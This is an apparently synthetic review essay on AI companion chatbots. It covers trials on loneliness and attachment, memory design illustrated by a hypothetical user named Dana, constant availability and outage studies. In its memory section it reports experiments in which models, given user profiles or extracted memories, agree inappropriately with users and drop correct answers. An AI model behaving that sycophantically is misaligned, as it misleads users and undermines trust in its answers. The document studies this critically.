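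The trial does establish that a chatbot's manner can change how attached people become. Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so the six-point difference in separation distress is an effect of the steering. The steering also increased interest in future AI companionship, and a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made people about five points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. These last two effects did not appear in the study of single sessions.

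Relationship-seeking made no discernible difference to participants' emotional or social health over the month. The researchers scored both by combining results from standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, which participants completed before and after the month. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial had a good chance of finding even a small average effect.

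The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session, and found that the policy group had improved a little while the emotional group had stayed level. They suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took time that could have gone to something more beneficial. This explanation relies on the comparison with the one-session group, to which people were not randomly assigned, so it is much less certain than the difference between the topics.

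The month-long trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones and had no group without a chatbot, so its null result doesn't show that chatbot use has no effect. Only 8% of participants had been using AI weekly for companionship or emotional support before the study. Ten minutes a day with an assigned chatbot may have little effect on people without that habit, and we may learn little from that about someone who spends three hours a night with a companion they chose.

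### People who choose how much to use

A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI came somewhat closer to that situation, because participants could use the chatbot as much as they liked. The trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), followed 981 people for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports that participants earned $100 and that the team had registered its questions in advance. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, about 11 per person per day.

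Neither the assigned voice nor the assigned topic had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use, although the assignments did change what people and the chatbot said.

Many accounts of the trial make it sound more conclusive than it was. In an article about a later study, 404 Media quoted a line from an earlier version of the paper, dated March 2025, that some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". The revised abstract omits that claim and states that no significant effects were detected, which is the safer statement to rely on.

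The trial's best-known finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever condition they were assigned to. Fang and colleagues also found more emotional dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot and felt socially drawn to it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but loneliness may equally have led people to use the chatbot more. The trial is no better than a survey at separating these explanations, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, although the result is unflattering to the company.

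Following people for longer can at least show whether chatbot use or loneliness changes first. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey, but only 979 answered all four. Between 26% and 30% reported social use in each survey.

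Folk and Dunn found mixed evidence that isolation and social chatbot use reinforce each other. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more chatbot use in the next, and people whose chatbot use had increased tended to report more isolation four months later. When the researchers replaced the single question on isolation with a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but greater chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection.

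Dunn explains the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* by saying that the broader measure captures a more stable self-image, which she wouldn't expect chatbot use to reshape, while feelings of isolation change more easily. Her explanation is plausible, but a result on only one of two measures is weaker than a result on both, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

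The order of events does not prove what caused them either. Suppose a woman gradually becomes depressed over a year. In the spring she talks to a chatbot more, and by the summer she feels more isolated. Her answers would fit the vicious circle even if the chatbot had no effect on her. Folk and Dunn tracked major events such as relocations and breakups, and found that breakups preceded a drop in social connection but no increase in chatbot use. But tracking such events would not detect a gradual decline in mental health.

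Neither of these studies concentrated on companion apps. Researchers in Diyi Yang's group at Stanford surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users for *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). About 240 of them also donated their chat logs. Respondents used chatbots more than Kirk's participants did. On average, they rated the statement that they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available 5 out of 7.

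The link between chatbot use and wellbeing varied greatly with what people used the chatbots for. The study's 2025 preprint reports that heavier users generally had higher wellbeing. But among people seeking companionship, heavier use and sharing more personal information were each associated with lower wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) adds that wellbeing was lower among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions.

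An article from Stanford University (2026) goes further than the study's design allows. It quotes Yang as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", and reports that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. But the survey captured people at a single point in time, so it can't show that chatbots caused these feelings. According to the study's supplement, the most revealing messages in the donated logs were about topics such as bereavement, abuse, addiction and suicidal thoughts. People with such troubles have lower wellbeing before they use a chatbot, and they have more to disclose.

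The logs also came from an unusual subset of participants. Donors had lower wellbeing than the others, disclosed more and were more often single. The researchers adjusted for differences between donors and non-donors, but no adjustment can show whether the distress or the disclosure came first. The finding is still useful to a provider as a description of its users. Someone who comes for company, stays for hours and confides a great deal is more likely than other users to be struggling, whether or not the chatbot is the cause.

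### Experiments on loneliness

The most encouraging evidence comes from shorter experiments that measured loneliness immediately after a conversation. In these experiments, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an AI companion reduced loneliness as much as a human stranger did, and more than a chatbot built for tasks. De Freitas and his three co-authors had expected feeling heard to matter more than the chatbot's conversational skill, such as replying promptly and keeping track of context, and the results supported this.

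A researcher quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review said the paper showed that companions "can reduce loneliness on par with human interactions", but the paper compared them with a first chat with a stranger, which is a modest standard. The experiments did not test whether a companion could match an evening with an old friend.

A longer study comparing a chatbot with another person had a different result. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 296 first-semester university students for *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, because many people are lonely at that time. For two weeks, some texted daily with a randomly chosen first-year student, some texted daily with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*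 (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

Chatting with Sam did leave students in a less negative mood than writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person, and Li suggests that chatting with Sam may have lacked the chance to care for someone else. De Freitas raises a simpler possible explanation, which is that a fellow student can become a friend or introduce someone to other people. De Freitas also notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, the study was comparing a person who was getting to know the students with a chatbot that started from scratch every day.

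The students also had many potential friends on campus. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. The survey of older adults in Guangzhou is consistent with her suggestion, but it found only a correlation.

Other trials give mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. The trial had 183 participants, according to De Freitas, and the comparison group played word games. A follow-up four weeks after the study found that the games had been more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive, though the people who used one had been assigned it and had not sought it out.

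People in that trial who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano propose that the chatbot influences people's social lives because they see it as humanlike. The trial assigned people to a companion but didn't control how humanlike they found it, so this part of the account is a correlation.

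By contrast, the six-week trial of a wellness companion among college students found lasting gains. The students became less lonely and felt more connected to their university, and their emotional and general wellbeing improved. This is the best evidence that chatbots can have benefits beyond the moment. However, the companion was built to improve wellbeing, unlike most chatbots that people confide in, and the comparison group received no app or other support. De Freitas, who describes the trial in his review, also co-authored the study.

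Averages can also hide a large benefit to a few people. De Freitas also cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 30 volunteered in open-ended answers that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Nobody can know what would have happened to them without it, but a trial of typical adults would probably miss such an effect. It could also miss serious harm to a similarly small group.

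### How relief can fail to add up

The loneliness experiments and the month-long trials measured different things, so their results can both be right even though they seem to conflict. A man's loneliness might sit at 60 on a 100-point scale, fall to 50 after a chat each evening, and climb back to 60 by the next evening. A researcher who questions him before and after every chat for a week will record seven drops of ten points, while one who questions him only at the start and on day 15 may record no change.

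De Freitas and his co-authors tested both single sessions and a week of daily use, and De Freitas reports that the relief recurred across the week but did not accumulate. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt 2.5 points better after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one. That small difference shrank over the month, and emotional health at the end was the same in both groups.

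Relief that wears off can still be worth having, but it becomes a problem when it replaces something that would have lasted. The students who texted a peer for two weeks became less lonely, even though they were also having brief exchanges on a phone. Someone who spends an evening with a chatbot instead of having that kind of contact loses the lasting benefit, and may not notice because the evening was pleasant. They lose nothing if they would otherwise have had no contact with anyone. Dunn makes the same point in the Association for Psychological Science's feature by comparing chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else.

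Whether chatbots displace human contact, and so make people lonelier, is harder to establish. Nearly all the evidence linking heavier use to worse outcomes comes from people who chose how much to use a chatbot. When researchers assigned the amount of use, they found small benefits or no effect on loneliness. The main exception is slightly worse emotional health after a month of emotional conversations. One possible reason for the difference is that unhappy people use chatbots more. Another is that the trials assigned too little use, for too short a time, to people who had no particular need of a companion.

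Both are probably partly true. The first is hard to dismiss because the panel found that isolation precedes chatbot use, and the trials involved too little use to rule out the second. A better test would be to recruit people who already spend hours a day with an AI companion, pay a random half of them to cut down for several months, and see whether they become less lonely and what they do with the time.

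Some uses of AI may have effects that outlast the chat because they lead people to do something afterward. In another experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half then prepared for it with an AI, and half talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

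## How memory affects the bond

A chatbot that helps someone prepare for a difficult conversation must store something from that chat to ask the next day how the conversation went. Many people would find the question thoughtful, but it also gives them a reason to come back. Memory could therefore support someone's life outside the chat or draw them further into it, and much depends on engineering choices that users seldom see.

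### From Monday's remark to Thursday's reply

Suppose Dana tells a chatbot on Monday that Sam, her partner of four years, has moved out. On Thursday she asks it for a quick dinner with chickpeas. Monday's news can affect Thursday's answer only if the product picks it up, stores it in some form until then and retrieves it when Dana writes again. The model then has to word a reply.

ChatGPT picks up such remarks automatically. When its memory launched in April 2024, it saved a note only on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 replacement, a background process that builds a picture of the user from past chats without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It can therefore remember the breakup without Dana deciding that it should. People often confide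 when they are upset, so a shared history may grow fastest when they are least inclined to think about it.

No product carries everything forward. OpenAI says in general terms that ChatGPT selects what to carry forward by relevance. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for a research system designed for AI companions. The system summarises each session and moves the summary to long-term memory if its importance score is at least 0.5 or if the session contained an emotional peak. Dana's Monday chat would qualify, but a calm chat on Wednesday about joining a running club might not. Over months, long-term memory could fill with summaries of Dana's worst evenings, and the companion might keep treating her as someone in crisis long after she had recovered.

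The form of storage also affects the bond. ChatGPT's older system keeps a list of separate facts, which is easy to check but goes out of date. Its newer one maintains a summary that is updated over time, so a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past trip once the dates have gone by. But a summary can also introduce interpretations. "Dana's partner moved out" could become "Dana finds it hard to be alone", which she never said. ChatGPT can also refer back to past chats, which preserve her exact words, but a thousand conversations are hard to review. The richer forms are more likely to make a chatbot feel irreplaceable, because Dana could retype a list of facts into another product in minutes but could not rebuild two years of conversation.

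On Thursday the product has to choose which memories to give the model. ChatGPT looks for context when it is likely to improve the answer. ZifaMem ranks memories with a formula:

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the new message. Strength depends on the memory's age, its importance, the emotion attached to it and how often the system has already used it. With invented but plausible values, Dana's request for a recipe might produce these scores:

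| Stored memory | Similarity | Strength | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam moved out on Monday | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.625 |
| Dana prefers vegetarian food | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.505 |

The memory of the breakup ranks first, even though she asked about chickpeas, because 65% of the score doesn't depend on her question. If using a memory also strengthens it, as the formula's inputs suggest, a painful event becomes easier to retrieve each time it comes up.

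This emphasis on emotion is deliberate, and by one measure it works. In tests by Fang and Xu's team across four language models, ZifaMem raised emotional intelligence scores by 11.4% compared with simply giving the model the whole raw history. Adding a separate module for tracking emotion to this memory made no measurable difference. But another AI model did the scoring, and the test covered only whether a reply recognised and engaged with remembered feelings, not how a person would feel about the companion after a month.

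### Three possible replies

A product without memory gives Dana a recipe for chickpea curry that serves four. The answer is slightly clumsy, and if she later wants to talk about Sam, she will have to explain again who he is. Retelling bad news can be painful. On the other hand, nothing in the reply encourages her to stay.

A product that uses its memory without saying so gives Dana a 20-minute vegetarian curry recipe for one and doesn't mention Sam. This is probably the most useful answer, but Dana may not realise why the recipe is for one. If she does, she may find it sadder than a recipe for four. The inference may also be wrong, perhaps because a friend is coming to dinner, and she can't correct it if she doesn't know it was made.

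The third product gives her the same recipe and adds, "How are you doing since Sam left? I'm here if you want to talk." If nobody else has asked her that day, she may be very glad of the question. But she may also have spent the afternoon keeping her mind off him. Either way, the product has turned a one-minute request into an opening for a conversation about her feelings.

That change of subject could matter more than the memory itself. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, about three times the effect of a warm manner. The gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some of the difference may come from the survey questions. One asked whether participants had acted on the chatbot's advice or used information from it, and career advice is easier to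 act on than an argument about UK policy. Even so, if memory regularly turns practical requests into emotional conversations, it could increase reliance without making the chatbot more likeable.

### What happened when researchers switched memory on and off

The same trial provides the best causal evidence on memory. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 999 participants to a chatbot with memory and 997 to one without. For the first group, a second model summarized each day's conversation, covering facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice they had received and anything the chatbot had said about itself. From the second day, the chatbot received these summaries with an instruction to use them.

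When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their earlier conversations, participants whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose chatbot did not. But memory did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, or change participants' emotional or social health. It moved people three points towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, compared with 14.5 points for a warm manner. It also made AI systems seem 4.5 points more conscious, compared with 11 points for a warm manner. The researchers say that memory improved some markers of the relationship but mostly had no effect.

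The margin of error on the friend rating was about 2.5 points, so the trial could detect even modest effects. The lack of effect on appeal therefore needs an explanation other than a small sample.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that warm chatbots create an illusion of personalisation. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those given a relationship-seeking chatbot rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those given a relationship-avoiding one. A chatbot that jokes and confides may seem to know the user even without memory, which would leave real memory with less to add. This can only be part of the explanation, because real memory raised people's impression of being remembered by about 50 points, roughly four times as much as warmth did. If that impression were a strong cause of attachment, the difference should have appeared in at least one of the study's measures of it.

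People may feel known mainly because of how a chatbot responds to what they have just said. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. In the study, 19 adults used an emotional support companion called PAIR for 14 days. PAIR updated its memory every evening, so its understanding of users should have improved over time, but their ratings of how well it understood them started high and did not reliably increase. Most participants credited its follow-up questions, and one felt understood "right from day one". Because everyone used the version with memory, the study cannot show what memory contributed, but the ratings fit the trial's result.

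The trial also had features that could have hidden a larger effect. Participants used the chatbot for ten minutes a day, little more than three hours in total, so they built up little shared history with it. They chose each day's topic from a list of 25, so details from a conversation about work might not have been relevant the next day in one about health. The researchers also fixed whether people discussed feelings or policy, so memory could not lead someone from a policy debate into talking about a breakup. This was sensible experimental design, but it prevented the trial from testing one of the more plausible routes to dependency.

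### When the shared past breaks down

Memory plays a much larger role in users' own accounts. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that appeared to come from teenagers. They argue that a chatbot feels like a partner in a relationship when it responds to the user in the moment, seems to share a past with them, and seems to be someone. A stored history provides the sense of a shared past, and it may also make the chatbot seem more like someone by making its character recognisable from one day to the next.

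In these posts, users mention memory mainly when it fails. They described reminding a character of the same things repeatedly because it kept forgetting them. Some kept written biographies, saved their prompts or copied old conversations to restore what the product had lost. Namvarpour and colleagues call this emotional labour, because the user has to remember for both sides. Others lost old chats they valued, and some worried that the company was keeping information they had tried to remove.

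The study can't show how common any of this is. A language model judged from each post whether a teenager had probably written it, and nobody verified the posters' ages. The search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, and the model that extracted quotations was instructed to prioritise dependence and difficulty stopping, so contented users of forgetful chatbots were unlikely to appear. The posts are good evidence of what a memory failure can feel like to someone who is already attached, but they only weakly support the claim that memory caused the attachment.

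PAIR's users were adults who had not sought a companion, and they complained of similar lapses. Twelve of the 19 said it had forgotten earlier context, and one had to repeat in a later session what she had told it that morning. Another found that it treated an event from three days before as current, even after a correction. Nine said their corrections did not last or that they had stopped making them, though six had seen PAIR take their feedback into account. These complaints show that people quickly come to expect a memory once a product appears to have one, though none of them amounts to grief.

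PAIR could also give remembered details too much weight. One person mentioned some occasional activities when signing up, and PAIR kept treating them as regular habits. People were impressed when PAIR recalled something more specific. One participant, who used to go straight home after work and feel inactive, began visiting a café instead, and PAIR later recalled the change and praised it. This is a small example of memory supporting a life outside the chat, since PAIR remembered something the user had done without it.

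The interviews and posts don't really contradict the trial. Kirk and colleagues compared people who had memory throughout with people who never had it, whereas the distressed users had come to count on a shared history and then lost part of it. Between friends, remembering that someone's mother has died does little to deepen the friendship, because it is expected, but forgetting would hurt. Memory may likewise do little to start a bond with a chatbot but make the bond easier to damage later.

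If attachment theory applies to companion chatbots, an unreliable memory could be worse than none. The theory predicts more clinging when care is unpredictable, and a chatbot that remembers a bereavement on Tuesday, forgets it on Wednesday and recalls it on Friday is unpredictable in this way. Researchers could test the idea by giving all participants a chatbot with reliable memory for several weeks, then making the memory fail intermittently for a randomly chosen group. They would need to tell participants in advance that the chatbot's behaviour might change, and to restore the memory afterwards.

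### A chatbot that knows the user may agree too readily

Memory can also make a chatbot more likely to agree with the user when it should not. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested 14 models on messages that called for some disagreement, such as a mistaken claim or a distorted view of oneself. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase.

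The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It was smaller, between 2.4 and 3.5 points, when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. A profile may therefore influence responses most when a user asks a short question at the start of a new chat. The researchers used invented users and messages designed to provoke agreement, and they describe the experiment as a stress test, so these figures are not estimates of how often such agreement occurs in real products.

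Other experiments also link memory to more sycophancy, but they differ on which models are affected. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, linked memory profiles to 45% more sycophantic agreement in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% more in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% more in GPT 4.1 Mini. They found no significant change in GPT 5.1. With Llama 4 Scout, past conversations increased agreement but profiles did not.

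Memory software can cause a model to adopt a user's wrong answers, so better models alone may not solve the problem. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a simulated user argued for a wrong answer to a scientific, medical or moral question. They later asked a model the same question and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation, and between 18% and 41% of the time when it received only what one of three commercial memory systems had extracted. On scientific and medical questions, the rate rose from about 1% to at most 4%.

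The researchers trace most of the increase to the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the chatbot's objection. One system, Mem0, produced nearly as much sycophancy after conversations where the chatbot had criticised the user's view as after ones where it had supported it. But Mem0's sycophancy rate fell from 42% to 7% when the user had conceded the point. Correct beliefs carried over just as strongly, so memory could also correct a model's mistakes when the user had been right.

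Some systems deliberately leave the chatbot's side of past conversations out of new sessions. *Memoria* (Sarin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory framework that builds a lasting profile of a user solely from the user's messages. The framework also summarises both sides of a conversation, but when the user starts a new session, the model receives only the profile.

The missing half could matter a great deal for Dana. Suppose she wrote on Monday that all her friends had taken Sam's side, and the chatbot pointed out that one of them, Amira, had rung her twice that day. If the product stores only "Dana's friends took Sam's side", then on Thursday the model can sympathise with her grievance but lacks the detail that might lead it to suggest inviting Amira to dinner. Memory could therefore contribute to displacement, one of the criteria for harmful dependency, even if the model became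 no warmer. None of these experiments involved real users over time, so this mechanism is plausible but unmeasured.

User profiles can also change how a model interprets emotions. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models standard tests of emotional understanding along with various user profiles. The models interpreted identical scenarios differently depending on the profile, even though the right answers did not depend on the user. Several of the stronger models were more accurate when the profile described a socially advantaged person. An AI companion might therefore be worst at understanding some of the people with the fewest alternatives.

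Bensal and colleagues found two ways to reduce sycophancy substantially with few extra resources. Memory software can include the chatbot's turns when it extracts information, and it can store a summary of the exchange instead of isolated snippets. Both methods recalled facts at least as well as existing memory systems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that products could also leave out the user's profile when a question calls for correction or disagreement. The answer would then be less personal when the user might want a personal one, and the product would have to recognise such questions before the model answers them.

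### Design options and what they cost

Designers who want to limit dependency have little direct evidence, because neither the trial nor the studies of users compared different kinds of memory control. Namvarpour and colleagues list a comparison of platform-controlled and user-controlled memory as future work. For now, designers have to judge the options by how they would work and what they would take away.

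**Visible and editable memory.** ChatGPT has a summary page that users can read and correct. It can also list under a reply some of the past chats, files or emails that contributed to it, so Dana could find out why her recipe was for one. Quan and colleagues recommend going further by dating each entry, linking it to the original conversation and separating what the user said from what the system inferred. "Dana finds it hard to be alone" would then appear as a guess she could delete.

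According to OpenAI's own documentation, the summary leaves some things out, and the list of sources may not include everything that shaped a reply. To remove a fact completely, Dana would have to delete the saved memory, the chat in which she mentioned it and any other source that contains it. Editing also takes effort, and she might have to read through a list of her own troubles. It might even strengthen the bond. Namvarpour and colleagues warn that greater ownership of a companion's memory could intensify attachment or make a loss feel more personal. Visible memory is still worth having, because people can't object to an inference they don't know about, but it would be a mistake to rely on it to prevent dependency.

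If the product stored emotional conversations separately from everyday requests, Monday's conversation about the breakup could not surface in answer to a question about chickpeas. ChatGPT already has a version of this called project-only memory, in which chats inside a project and chats outside it can't refer to each other. It separates topics only if the user sets it up, so it would not have helped Dana unless she had planned ahead for the breakup.

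Automatically separating practical memories from emotional ones would be difficult because some, such as a user's mention of cooking for one, are both. Quan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to restrict what they said about a problem at work but would still like their schedule to inform advice about sleep. They propose permissions for particular details, which are more flexible than separate stores but also more complicated. Separation also creates a safety risk. If someone talks about suicide on Monday and asks about medication doses on Thursday, the assistant needs the earlier conversation to respond safely. OpenAI says it makes limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations even when a user has turned memory off. Any strict separation would need a similar exception, and users should know about it.

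**Expiry.** A product can let memories fade. Memoria prioritizes recent information by giving each stored fact a weight that shrinks exponentially with age. If the half-life were two weeks, Dana's breakup would have about 6% of its original weight after eight weeks. The companion would gradually stop treating Dana as newly single, much as a tactful friend would.

But some griefs last longer than eight weeks, and a companion that seemed to have forgotten a death would cause the kind of distress that users describe. A memory whose weight has faded also still exists, and a closely matching question can bring it back. Quan and colleagues therefore want users to set retention periods, after which the content disappears from both the summaries and the original record. A reasonable compromise would be for the product to remember the death for as long as the user wants, but stop bringing up the user's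 feelings about it unprompted after a few weeks.

**Asking before recalling.** It makes more sense for the chatbot to ask Dana on Monday, once she has finished talking about the breakup, whether she would like it to follow up or wait for her to raise the subject. Asking on Thursday whether it may take Monday's conversation into account would remind her of the breakup just as surely as mentioning it. But asking on Monday adds an administrative question to a raw moment, and her answer may change by Thursday. If the product asked after every disclosure, people would soon agree without reading.

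ChatGPT mostly lets users object to a reminder after it appears. They can select "Don't mention this again" or state in the memory summary which topics ChatGPT should raise and when. Selecting "Don't mention this again" reduces later references without deleting the source, but it can't prevent the first unwelcome reminder. General assistants would do better to use practical details without comment by default and wait for the user to bring up painful subjects. Some lonely people would miss being asked, so they should be able to choose a chatbot that checks in.

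**Remembering the user's friends, goals and stated limits.** The other options restrict what a product remembers or says, while this one uses memory to encourage the user's friendships and goals. A companion that knows Dana used to cook with Amira could suggest doubling the recipe and inviting her. If Dana has said she wants to join a running club, it could ask about the club instead of about Sam. These prompts would make memory serve as a secure base, the marker of attachment with the weakest evidence from AI companions. ZifaMem's rule would tend to miss such details, because a remark about a running club seldom comes with an emotional peak, so designers would have to deliberately score them as important.

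Amira never agreed to have a company store information about her. If the friendship has ended, or if Amira is the person Dana most needs to avoid, a cheerful suggestion to ring her would do harm. Reminders about goals can also turn into nagging, especially for someone who is depressed and already feels they are failing. The product would need to update its details about Dana's friends and goals often, treat her account of her friends as her view at the time, and stop making a suggestion once she declines it.

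Limits that users set have to be handled differently from other memories. If Dana has asked the chatbot not to let her talk past midnight, a search for memories that resemble her current message won't find that request while she is writing about Sam. The product has to include the request and the current time in the instructions the model receives with every message. Its designers also have to decide what the model does at midnight when Dana says that tonight is an exception. Giving way will teach her that the limit means nothing, but refusing may cut her off on a night when she has nobody else to talk to. The model could remind her why she set the limit, offer to save the conversation for the morning, and let her decide.

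## How constant availability affects use

Dana needs a midnight limit because the chatbot is always available, so she has to end every conversation herself. A friend on the phone gets tired, has work in the morning or wants to talk about her own week, and sooner or later she ends the call even if Dana would happily go on.

Constant availability makes it easy to start a conversation. A user can write at three in the morning without waking anyone, get an answer in seconds, and write again twenty minutes later without worrying about being a burden. De Freitas points out that people can stay close to a companion with very little effort, and some of the Replika users in the interviews he cites had made the app part of their lunch or bedtime routine. In the survey of American teenagers that he cites, a third had at some point discussed a serious matter with an AI companion instead of another person.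 Availability may not have been their main reason, since embarrassment could also lead them to do this, but it means that turning to the companion takes almost no effort.

Human relationships end through moves, quarrels and deaths, but an AI companion may persist indefinitely. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, call this the absence of natural endpoints and propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that it can harm users. A companion that is always available can also come to seem as if it is always waiting for the user. The paper quotes a Replika user who had stopped talking to the companion for about a day and was troubled by how it would manage if the user could never come back.

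### From distress to relief and back

Easy contact could gradually change Dana's habits. When something upsets her, she writes to the chatbot and feels better, so the next time she writes a little sooner. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. The speed of the reply matters. If Dana had to wait until Amira finished work, her mood might lift in the meantime, or she might go for a run. When relief arrives within a minute of writing, she will naturally credit the chatbot.

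Suppose that in April Dana writes to the assistant only when her distress reaches 70 on a 100-point scale, and that by June she writes at 40, a level she would once have handled on her own. She may now have more conversations with it than in April even though her life has become calmer. She also has fewer chances to learn that distress at 40 usually passes by itself, and she tells Amira about less of her distress.

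The first steps in this loop have reasonable support. Folk and Dunn found that isolation tends to precede chatbot use, and in De Freitas's experiments a conversation relieved loneliness for a while. The evidence that this relief brings people back sooner is much weaker. Kirk and colleagues asked people to talk to the chatbot once every weekday, so their trial couldn't show whether people would have come back sooner each time if they had chosen when to talk.

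Some teenagers describe something like the whole loop. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examines posts about Character.AI, many of which suggested that use had grown over time. One teenager felt "really anxious every time I'm not online, missing my bot", but also felt bad while chatting because the bots were fake. This teenager seems to have still felt drawn to the chats after they stopped bringing relief, which resembles wanting without liking. But such self-selected accounts can't show how often comfort leads to this pattern.

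A more direct test would be to ask companion users to rate their distress each time they open the app. If the loop is operating, the average rating should fall over the months while the number of openings rises. If people were only getting happier, both should fall.

Even a strong loop needn't be harmful. Someone who calms down in five minutes, sleeps properly and rings her sister the next day has used the relief well. But the relief can do harm if it removes the discomfort that would have prompted her to ring.

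### Reliable comfort and unreliable service

Through reinforcement alone, Dana would return to a chatbot more often the more dependably it comforted her. Attachment theory partly suggests the opposite. If the chatbot served as a secure base, its constant availability might leave her less preoccupied with it. De Freitas therefore lists consistent availability among the features designers should keep. Both processes could operate in the same person, and the theory does not predict which would have the stronger effect.

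The theory is clearer about intermittent availability, which should make users cling more. De Freitas applies this to app updates, but the reasoning also applies to outages, message quotas that run out in the middle of an argument, and paywalls. Paywalls might be the worst of these, since the user can restore access by paying and is most tempted to pay when upset.

Outages are a rough natural test because they remove the companion for all users at once, without warning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied posts made during outages in a Character.AI Reddit community with about 2.5 million members. During one outage described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, posting rose to more than 30 times its usual rate of about 33 posts an hour. Posts also became more negative during outages. Many described anxiety, depression or restlessness, which AISI classes as withdrawal symptoms. Some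 people reported losing sleep or neglecting responsibilities, and others asked fellow users for support.

The surge in posts is weak evidence of dependency. A thousand posts in an hour is very few for a community of 2.5 million members, and when any popular service fails, people go to a forum to ask whether it has failed for everyone. An outage of an online game with a community of similar size would be a fair comparison. The descriptions of withdrawal are stronger evidence, because few people lose sleep over a broken app, but AISI gives no count of them. The posts also don't show whether the distress comes from attachment to a companion or from the interruption of a habit.

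Users' behavior after service returns would be more informative. If unpredictable absence makes people anxious, those who tried to reach their companion during an outage should check on it more often in the following days, even after catching up on the missed conversation. Providers could test this with logs they already have.

### Who makes the first move

In all of this, the user starts the conversation. If the product sends messages, a notification can also start the loop, even when Dana is content. It might remind her of a problem she had forgotten, or make her want to open the app when nothing is wrong. But someone who is depressed or isolated may never reach out, and a message could be the most valuable thing the product does for them.

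What triggers a message matters more than its contents. A reminder that Dana asked for on Monday carries out her own decision, and a message about a price rise responds to an outside event. But a message sent because she hasn't opened the product for three days responds to her absence, so the more she succeeded in cutting down, the more of these messages she would receive.

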